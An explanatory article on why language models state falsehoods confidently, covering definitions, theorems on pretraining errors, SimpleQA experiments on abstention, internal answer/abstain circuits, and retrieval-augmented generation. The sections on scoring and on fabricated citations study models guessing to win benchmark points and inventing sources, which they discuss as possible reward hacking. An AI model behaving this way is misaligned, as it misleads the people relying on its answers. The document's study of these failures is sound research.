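# Reducing false answers from language models by retrieval grounding and machine-generated labels

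## What counts as a hallucination, and what do grounding and labelling try to change?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One common remedy, retrieval grounding, gives the model documents found for the question and has it answer from them. Another, the machine-generated label, adds a notice that an AI system wrote the text, without changing the text itself.

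A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in building one. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it on selected examples or rewarding outputs that people prefer. The model stores facts only as a by-product of this training, spread across the connection strengths, so it has no list in which to look up an answer. The finished product combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Retrieval and labels usually belong to that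 surrounding software, so a company can add either without training a new model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it didn't know.

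### Why definitions differ

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, so they judge a model's output against facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant only a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the original article did not support, even if the passage was true. Later, as models became more capable, many researchers started using it for factual error in general.

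The older and newer meanings can conflict on whether a sentence is a hallucination. Suppose a user gives a model a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. As Liu and colleagues point out, a researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Surveys often keep both meanings under separate names. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for conflict with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for text unfaithful to the input.

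Some researchers would drop factual error from the definition. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is false, since Paris had held the Games that summer, but it is consistent with the training data, so this definition classes it as a factual error and not a hallucination. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though the Games were held there.

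They separate the two faults because each needs a different repair, and because checking consistency with the training data does not require anyone to settle what is true. This division is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix. It is less useful to the person who asked about the Olympics, who gets a wrong answer either way and cannot inspect the training data. Most outside researchers cannot inspect it either, because few developers publish it in full.

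Liu and colleagues try to fit all these usages into one scheme. Anyone who measures hallucination has to choose a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), decide what part of it the model can see, and decide which source takes priority when two conflict. An output *y* is then split into its separate claims, *C(y)*, and a truth function marks each claim true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false, however long the answer is. Claims that nobody can verify do not count. Because the scheme leaves the choice of reference world open, a result such as "40% fewer hallucinations" means little unless the reference world is specified.

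Citations add another standard, because an answer that links to a source also claims that the source supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) graded legal research tools on whether their answers were true and whether the cited sources supported them, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it failed either test. This is the most useful definition for someone who has to act on an answer. A hallucination, then, is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that wrongly claims a source supports it.

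### One question, five outcomes

A statement is correct if it is true of the world, and grounded if the supplied or cited documents support it, whether or not it is true. A claim is misgrounded if its cited source does not support it.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) devised a simple test of whether a source supports a statement. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to P, S", where P is the source and S is the statement. The reader may draw modest inferences, so a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although it never states his age. The test deliberately leaves open whether P is right, and Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate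 measurement.

The British minimum wage illustrates the difference between correctness and groundedness. On 1 April 2026 the rate for workers aged 21 and over rose from £12.21 to £12.71 an hour, according to the Low Pay Commission's *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026). Suppose someone asks a chatbot in December 2026 for the current minimum wage for a 30-year-old.

| Answer | Source the chatbot cites | Correct? | Grounded? | Hallucination? |
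|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12.71 | The April 2026 announcement | Yes | Yes | No |
| £12.71 | A page about holiday pay | Yes | No (misgrounded) | Yes |
| £12.21 | A page that gives £12.21 as the current rate, unrevised since 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| £14.00 | The April 2026 announcement, which contains no such figure | No | No (misgrounded) | Yes |
| "These documents do not give the current rate" | None | No figure offered | Does not apply | No (abstention) |

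A researcher who checks the four figures only against real-world facts finds two hallucinations, £12.21 and £14.00. One who checks only against the cited page also finds two, £14.00 and the £12.71 with the holiday-pay link. Checking against both gives three, even though the chatbot is the same each time.

The errors also differ in how easily a reader can catch them. Anyone who opens the link will see that the holiday-pay page is irrelevant and that £14.00 doesn't appear in the announcement. But a reader who checks £12.21 will find it on the page and become more confident in a wrong answer. They would need a newer document to discover the mistake.

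A correct answer can become this kind of error as time passes. *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the government had approved a 3.9% rise from 1 April 2027, and *UK Sets 2027 Minimum Wage* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the new rate at £13.21. If a chatbot still answers £12.71 from the 2026 announcement on that day, its answer will be wrong but just as faithful to its source as before.

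The last row of the table is abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or that the documents do not contain the answer. Kalai and colleagues also count asking for more context as abstention, and report that OpenAI ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Bang and colleagues note that abstention prevents a hallucination without supplying knowledge. The person who asked about the minimum wage still does not know it, and if the April 2026 announcement was among the documents, abstaining was a failure. A chatbot that declined every question would be useless but have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the share of questions answered.

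### Closed book and open book

Retrieval grounding is usually compared to an open-book exam. In closed-book use, a model answers from what it learned in training, like a student working from memory. If its training data ended in the summer of 2025, the best answer it can give for the minimum wage is £12.21. In open-book use, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model answers from those passages. Engineers call the usual technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, retrieval changes what the model can see, but not what it learned in training. It helps only if the passages are the right ones and up to date, and the model uses them correctly.

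Recalling facts and answering from a supplied document are different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored the same models on both. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the grounding part asks for long answers based on a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on recall, against 30.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 36.2% on grounding, against Gemini's 69.9%. Developers have since replaced both models. Because the two parts use different questions and different scoring, the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much a document helps, but the reversal is large enough to rule out choosing a model for open-book work by its closed-book score.

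### Labels, trust and reliance

A machine-generated label, such as the words "AI-generated" above a summary, indicates where a text came from. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels on social media, describes a distinction between process-based labels, about how the content was produced, and harm-based labels, about its potential to mislead. An error warning, by contrast, alerts readers that an answer may be wrong. The familiar line "AI can make mistakes" combines the two. A plain machine-generated label would be the same on every row of the minimum-wage table, so it would not help a reader choose between £12.71 and £12.21.

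Such a label works only by influencing the reader, and researchers distinguish the reader's trust from their reliance. Trust is a person's stated belief that an answer or system is dependable, while reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects an answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, takes this distinction from the human-factors researchers Lee and See. It cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how much people rely on AI but not how much they trust it.

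People can even use a source they distrust more than one they trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but relied on it anyway, because they could use it at any hour without being judged. One student who knew that AI hallucinates admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight students from one field cannot establish how common this is, but they are enough to show that a questionnaire about trust may be a poor guide to behaviour.

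Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure appropriate reliance, and they warn against treating agreement with the AI as evidence of it. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but will catch none of its errors.

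### What each remedy can change

Grounding aims to reduce the number of false answers a system gives, while a label can affect only the share of those answers that readers accept. The number of false answers readers accept depends on both.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and readers accept 80% of all answers, right or wrong. They accept 80 false answers. If grounding halves the errors and readers behave as before, they accept 40. A label that made readers warier of everything, so that they accepted only 40% of answers, would also reduce the number of false answers accepted to 40. But those readers would reject 540 of the 900 right answers, up from 180. To avoid rejecting more right answers, they would have to become warier of the wrong answers specifically, and the label doesn't help them identify those.

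In practice the two quantities are not fully independent. Grounded answers often come with links, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they provide weak support. If readers accepted all 50 remaining errors because of the links, grounding would have cut the false answers they accept from 80 to 50 instead of to 40. Whether labels affect readers has to be tested by experiment. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites evidence that a label can shift judgments of identical content, while *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found labelled messages about as persuasive as unlabelled ones. In either case, a label does not correct the answer of £12.21, which is still 50 pence an hour less than the worker is owed.

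## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

Kalai and colleagues proposed a two-part explanation in *Nature* in April 2026. Pretraining leaves a model prone to some false statements, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Later training should remove them, but most tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing, so some guessing persists. The first part rests on theorems and the second is mainly an argument about incentives, so they need to be checked differently.

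### From writing text to checking it

The simplest case is a question about someone's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

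To explain such errors, they compare writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. Judging validity is an ordinary classification problem, and statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers make errors. If poor classification implies errors in writing, that research also applies to hallucination.

The argument starts with all plausible texts and divides them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the items in the classification test come from the distribution that produced the training text, which the theorem assumes to contain no errors. The other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test as it stands, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues then prove that

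err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Take every text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model generates a text from that group and how often one occurs in the training distribution.

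The factor of 2 comes from how the test is mixed. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model rates an error above the threshold, it generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. Now suppose the model rates many valid texts below the threshold. If δ is small, the model must generate low-rated texts about as often as they appear in the training distribution. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the valid ones have a probability of at most |V|/|E| and the rest must be errors.

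Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes all of them as errors. This classification is correct for every date except the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

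The theorem is consistent with a model that always replies "I don't know" and so makes no errors, because of δ. If the people who wrote the training text always gave a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply they never gave, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side is below zero. A model that has not learned the date can therefore avoid the error only by departing from the pattern of its training text.

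### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining discourages that departure. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to text that then appeared. If a model generates its high-rated texts too often, scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, so δ is close to zero if training has reached a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the loss. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, which is probably true of large networks.

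Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated without knowing which days will be wet. A small δ is similarly weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. A calibrated model can therefore still hallucinate. Its uncertainty about an unseen birthday may be perfectly accurate, but when it has to produce text, it picks one of the dates.

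OpenAI's measurements fit the prediction. Kalai and colleagues report that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred outputs.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it has to have seen each birthday because birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model will get wrong using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

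The expected errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, so even a model that remembered all of that data perfectly would make them. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not in the notebook. In the same way, if a large share of birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others are probably missing from it.

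In their proof, which appears in a supplement, Kalai and colleagues consider a person whose birthday is missing from the training data. Nothing in the data depends on that birthday, so they can treat it as if it were picked at random after training. No training method could do better than chance at guessing a date that hasn't been picked yet.

The full bound subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

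sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee about 18%. The "at least 20%" is therefore a rounded version of what the theorem gives for very large datasets. It is also close to the best possible bound, since there is a calibrated method, which memorises everything it sees and guesses about the rest, whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate.

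Almost all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is near zero and the theorem implies no errors. Models rarely get them wrong. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship more directly with n-gram models, simple programs that predict a word from the few words before it, and with language models that learned from examples in the prompt. They varied the share of once-seen facts, then held it fixed and changed the calibration by giving some training examples extra weight. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support the theory.

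Models make errors when they lack facts, but also when they represent available information badly. Kalai and colleagues call this second cause a poor model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives text in fragments, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data. The theorem doesn't cover these errors because it assumes the training data contains no falsehoods.

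### Why guessing pays

Developers try to remove these errors in post-training, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues think that the way tests are scored holds back further progress. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

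The importance of the proof depends on how many tests score this way. In a review of ten influential tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply might get 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations might get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a bias in the scoring can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the test.

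Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is ahead, despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, a penalty of about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts the two level, and any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

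Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − L(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain, while one that is 90% likely to be right would gain 0.6 and should answer. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the scoring is the same as ordinary accuracy.

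Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some human exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, which means stating the scoring rule in the question. If the rubric is closed, a model can't tell whether it is taking a quiz or advising someone on the capacity of a lift. When they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, which suggests that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on questions it was likely to get wrong.

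### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They chose a simple consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The check relies on a guessing model often giving a different answer the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday.

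They ran the check in February 2026 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell below gives the result without the check and then with it. "Net score" means right answers minus wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers, closed rubric | Accuracy, closed | Net score, closed | Accuracy, open | Net score, open |
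|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the closed rubric, the check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude and by about two thirds for the other three models. It also lowered accuracy for all four, because some of the answers it withheld were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check. With the open rubric, the check improved every score, including accuracy.

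The accuracy result is less impressive than it looks, because it used a different check. When models were told to guess freely, abstaining made no sense, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. Choosing between two answers should help a little. The net scores are a fairer comparison, but there the check also helped under the closed rubric, so most of the benefit comes from penalising errors at all. Stating the scoring rule has a separate effect. Without the check, adding the rule to the question was enough to raise GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

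Even so, the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident, but it doesn't show that scoring caused the overconfidence, because the experiment changed only the prompts, not the training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models rewarded during reinforcement learning for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is the effect that Kalai and colleagues predict. Test scores are probably not the only incentive, though. *On the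 Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their ratings can learn the same preference, regardless of what leaderboards reward.

### The problem of invented references

References to books and academic articles are hard for the theory to explain. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and other people cite it, so most references should appear in the training data several times. Kalai and colleagues accept that this implies a low singleton rate, and that references have nevertheless been a prominent source of hallucinations. They respond that the singleton rate sets only a minimum for the error rate, and that the extra errors may come from a poor model. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

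This is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test. If errors on rare facts count as support and errors on common facts count as poor fit, the theory is compatible with almost any pattern of errors. The letter-counting example had independent evidence, because a different model got the answer right. Kalai and colleagues offer no such comparison for references.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, followed models through post-training to study the references they give. He put 900 questions on US case law, medicine and other academic subjects to 12 versions of openly available models, including base models, which have had only pretraining, and versions of the same models after each later stage. He registered his predictions before collecting data. He counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented or did not support the claim.

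On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. The base models mostly didn't cite anything, so they had few chances to invent a citation. The base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, against 76.3% for the finished version. The low starting rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliable base models are, and the rise doesn't clearly contradict the theory that pretraining creates the errors and post-training should reduce them.

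The effect of the prompt is clearer because the model stays the same. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, fabrication in the post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced 28.4 percentage points less fabrication than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. When Naboulsi instead told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 31.9% of answers across all the models contained a citation, compared with 67.7% with no instruction. That resembles the effect of an open rubric, though a model that stops citing may also leave out real references.

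Naboulsi concludes that rewards may have taught the models to invent sources, but that this is unproven, and the models may simply be following the instruction to provide citations. He had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest, but it didn't. Most of the increase also came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, before the stages that use preferences and rewards. The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

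His results do at least show why the theorem cannot settle the question for chatbots. The theorem applies to any language model, but it sets a useful minimum only when δ is small, and post-training tends to increase δ. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. For the products people use, the case rests on the argument about incentives, which is plausible and has some experimental support but does not prove how any particular model learned to behave.

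### What happens inside the network

If models guess because guessing is rewarded, their networks might contain signs of uncertainty that do not appear in their answers. Researchers have started to look for these signs by altering a network's internal activity and observing how the output changes.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of internal "can't answer" features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information. When a question mentions somebody familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it declines. The researchers then artificially activated the "known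 answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features had the same effect.

Anthropic found that this can also happen without interference. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the name alone may switch off the default, and the model makes up something plausible. This could help explain invented references, since a well-known author's name might suppress the "can't answer" features even when the model cannot recall any of the author's titles. It would also mean that half-familiar subjects are riskier than unknown ones, which the singleton rate alone doesn't predict. However, even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

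Similarly, Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified internal directions that reflect whether a model recognises an entity. They could make a model refuse questions about known entities, or invent attributes for unknown ones, by strengthening these directions. The directions they found in a base model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused a signal from pretraining.

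In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a larger study from September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found a less clear-cut pattern. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produces its first word, it gives every possible word a score. They took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference meant the model was leaning towards answering, and the sign matched whether it then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones to some extent. But it was still positive for between 11% and 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

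To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstaining were in later layers and often acted too late or too weakly to reverse the result.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified or removed these components. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstention on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. With far stronger amplification, the answering components eliminated nearly all needless abstention, whereas the abstention components never eliminated false answers, even at a thousand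 times their normal strength. When the abstention components were removed, more models' decisions flipped towards answering, as expected. Surprisingly, removing the answering components also flipped decisions mostly towards answering, and it made the models much worse at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, so the "answering" components do more than push for an answer.

They also trained a small separate classifier to predict from the activity of these components whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own scores, and it reduced needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network evidently contained more information about whether a question could be answered than it used.

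These accounts differ on what comes first. In Anthropic's account, the model declines by default until something familiar suppresses the refusal, whereas Nguyen and colleagues find that a tendency to answer builds up early and a late correction fails to stop it. The difference may come from the models, the methods or the questions, since asking about an unfamiliar name is different from asking a question with no answer. Both find a signal against answering that a signal in favour can override, which fits the idea that guessing is partly a habit and not only a result of missing knowledge. Neither traces the habit to how tests are scored. Nguyen and colleagues also do not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may have little to do with an error such as giving last year's minimum wage.

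### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim, made by several writers, that language models will always hallucinate. They argue that this is true only of base models, and describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala (2025) said in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

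The disagreement is largely about whether a model may abstain. There are questions no computer could answer in a reasonable time, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, and a model that must answer every question will get some of them wrong. If "I don't know" counts as a valid reply, the model can avoid those errors.

The database example proves the point, but nobody would use such a system as a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or leave out some valid text. Zero hallucination is therefore possible, but only with a loss of coverage. The results for GPT-5-mini give an idea of how large that loss is at present,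 since it abstained on nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions and was still wrong more often than it was right.

Search can recover some of that coverage, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to guess it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. They add that their argument about scoring also applies to models with search, since a guess still scores higher than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. Search may also not help with errors like the miscounted Ds, where the word was already in the prompt.

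## How is a model restricted to retrieved documents?

In retrieval grounding, search software selects text to add to the model's prompt. Developers usually restrict the model to that text with a written instruction, which the model may not follow.

The name retrieval-augmented generation comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Developers have since changed most of the method's parts but kept their basic order.

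### From the manual to the answer

Suppose a company makes a dishwasher called the D40 and runs a chatbot that answers questions from the dishwasher's manual. (The dishwasher, the manual and the scores below are invented.) One owner asks, "My dishwasher shows error E7. What should I do?" Another asks, "How many decibels does the D40 make?" The manual explains E7 but gives no noise level.

The company first chooses the documents, which should include the current manual but not older editions, where E7 might mean something else. A single manual could go into the prompt whole. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, recommends this for collections under 200,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 500 pages. Larger collections, such as the manuals for all the company's products, need a search, which follows the same steps as for the D40.

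Software then splits the documents into passages, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens. A passage can become useless without the text around it. "Clean the filter and straighten the drain hose" will not turn up in a search for the code E7 if the code was in a heading that ended up in another passage. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions from research papers, avoids this by splitting papers at section boundaries, putting the section titles at the start of each passage and keeping tables whole. Anthropic had a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage, such as the company and quarter that a sentence about revenue refers to.

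Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software does this once for the passages and again for each new question, and then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

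The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the vector for the E7 question is (2, 1, 2), the one for the manual's general passage on error codes is (2, 2, 1), and the one for its passage on monthly filter cleaning is (0, 4, 3). The general passage scores 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89, and the cleaning passage scores 10/(3 × 5), or 0.67. Without dividing by the vectors' lengths, the cleaning passage would score higher, 10 to 8, only because its vector is longer.

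| Passage in the D40 manual | Cosine similarity to the E7 question | Keyword rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If the display shows an error code, the machine has stopped." | 0.89 | 2 | 2 |
| "E4: the door is open. Push until it clicks." | 0.84 | no match | 3 |
| "E7: water is not draining. Clean the filter and straighten the drain hose." | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| "Clean the filter once a month under running water." | 0.67 | no match | 4 |

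If the prompt has room for only two passages, ranking by cosine similarity alone leaves out the one that answers the question, because the error-code passages all have similar meanings and the embedding model hardly distinguishes E7 from E4. Many systems therefore add a keyword search. The standard method, BM25, matches the exact words of the question and gives more weight to rare ones, so it ranks the only passage containing "E7" first.

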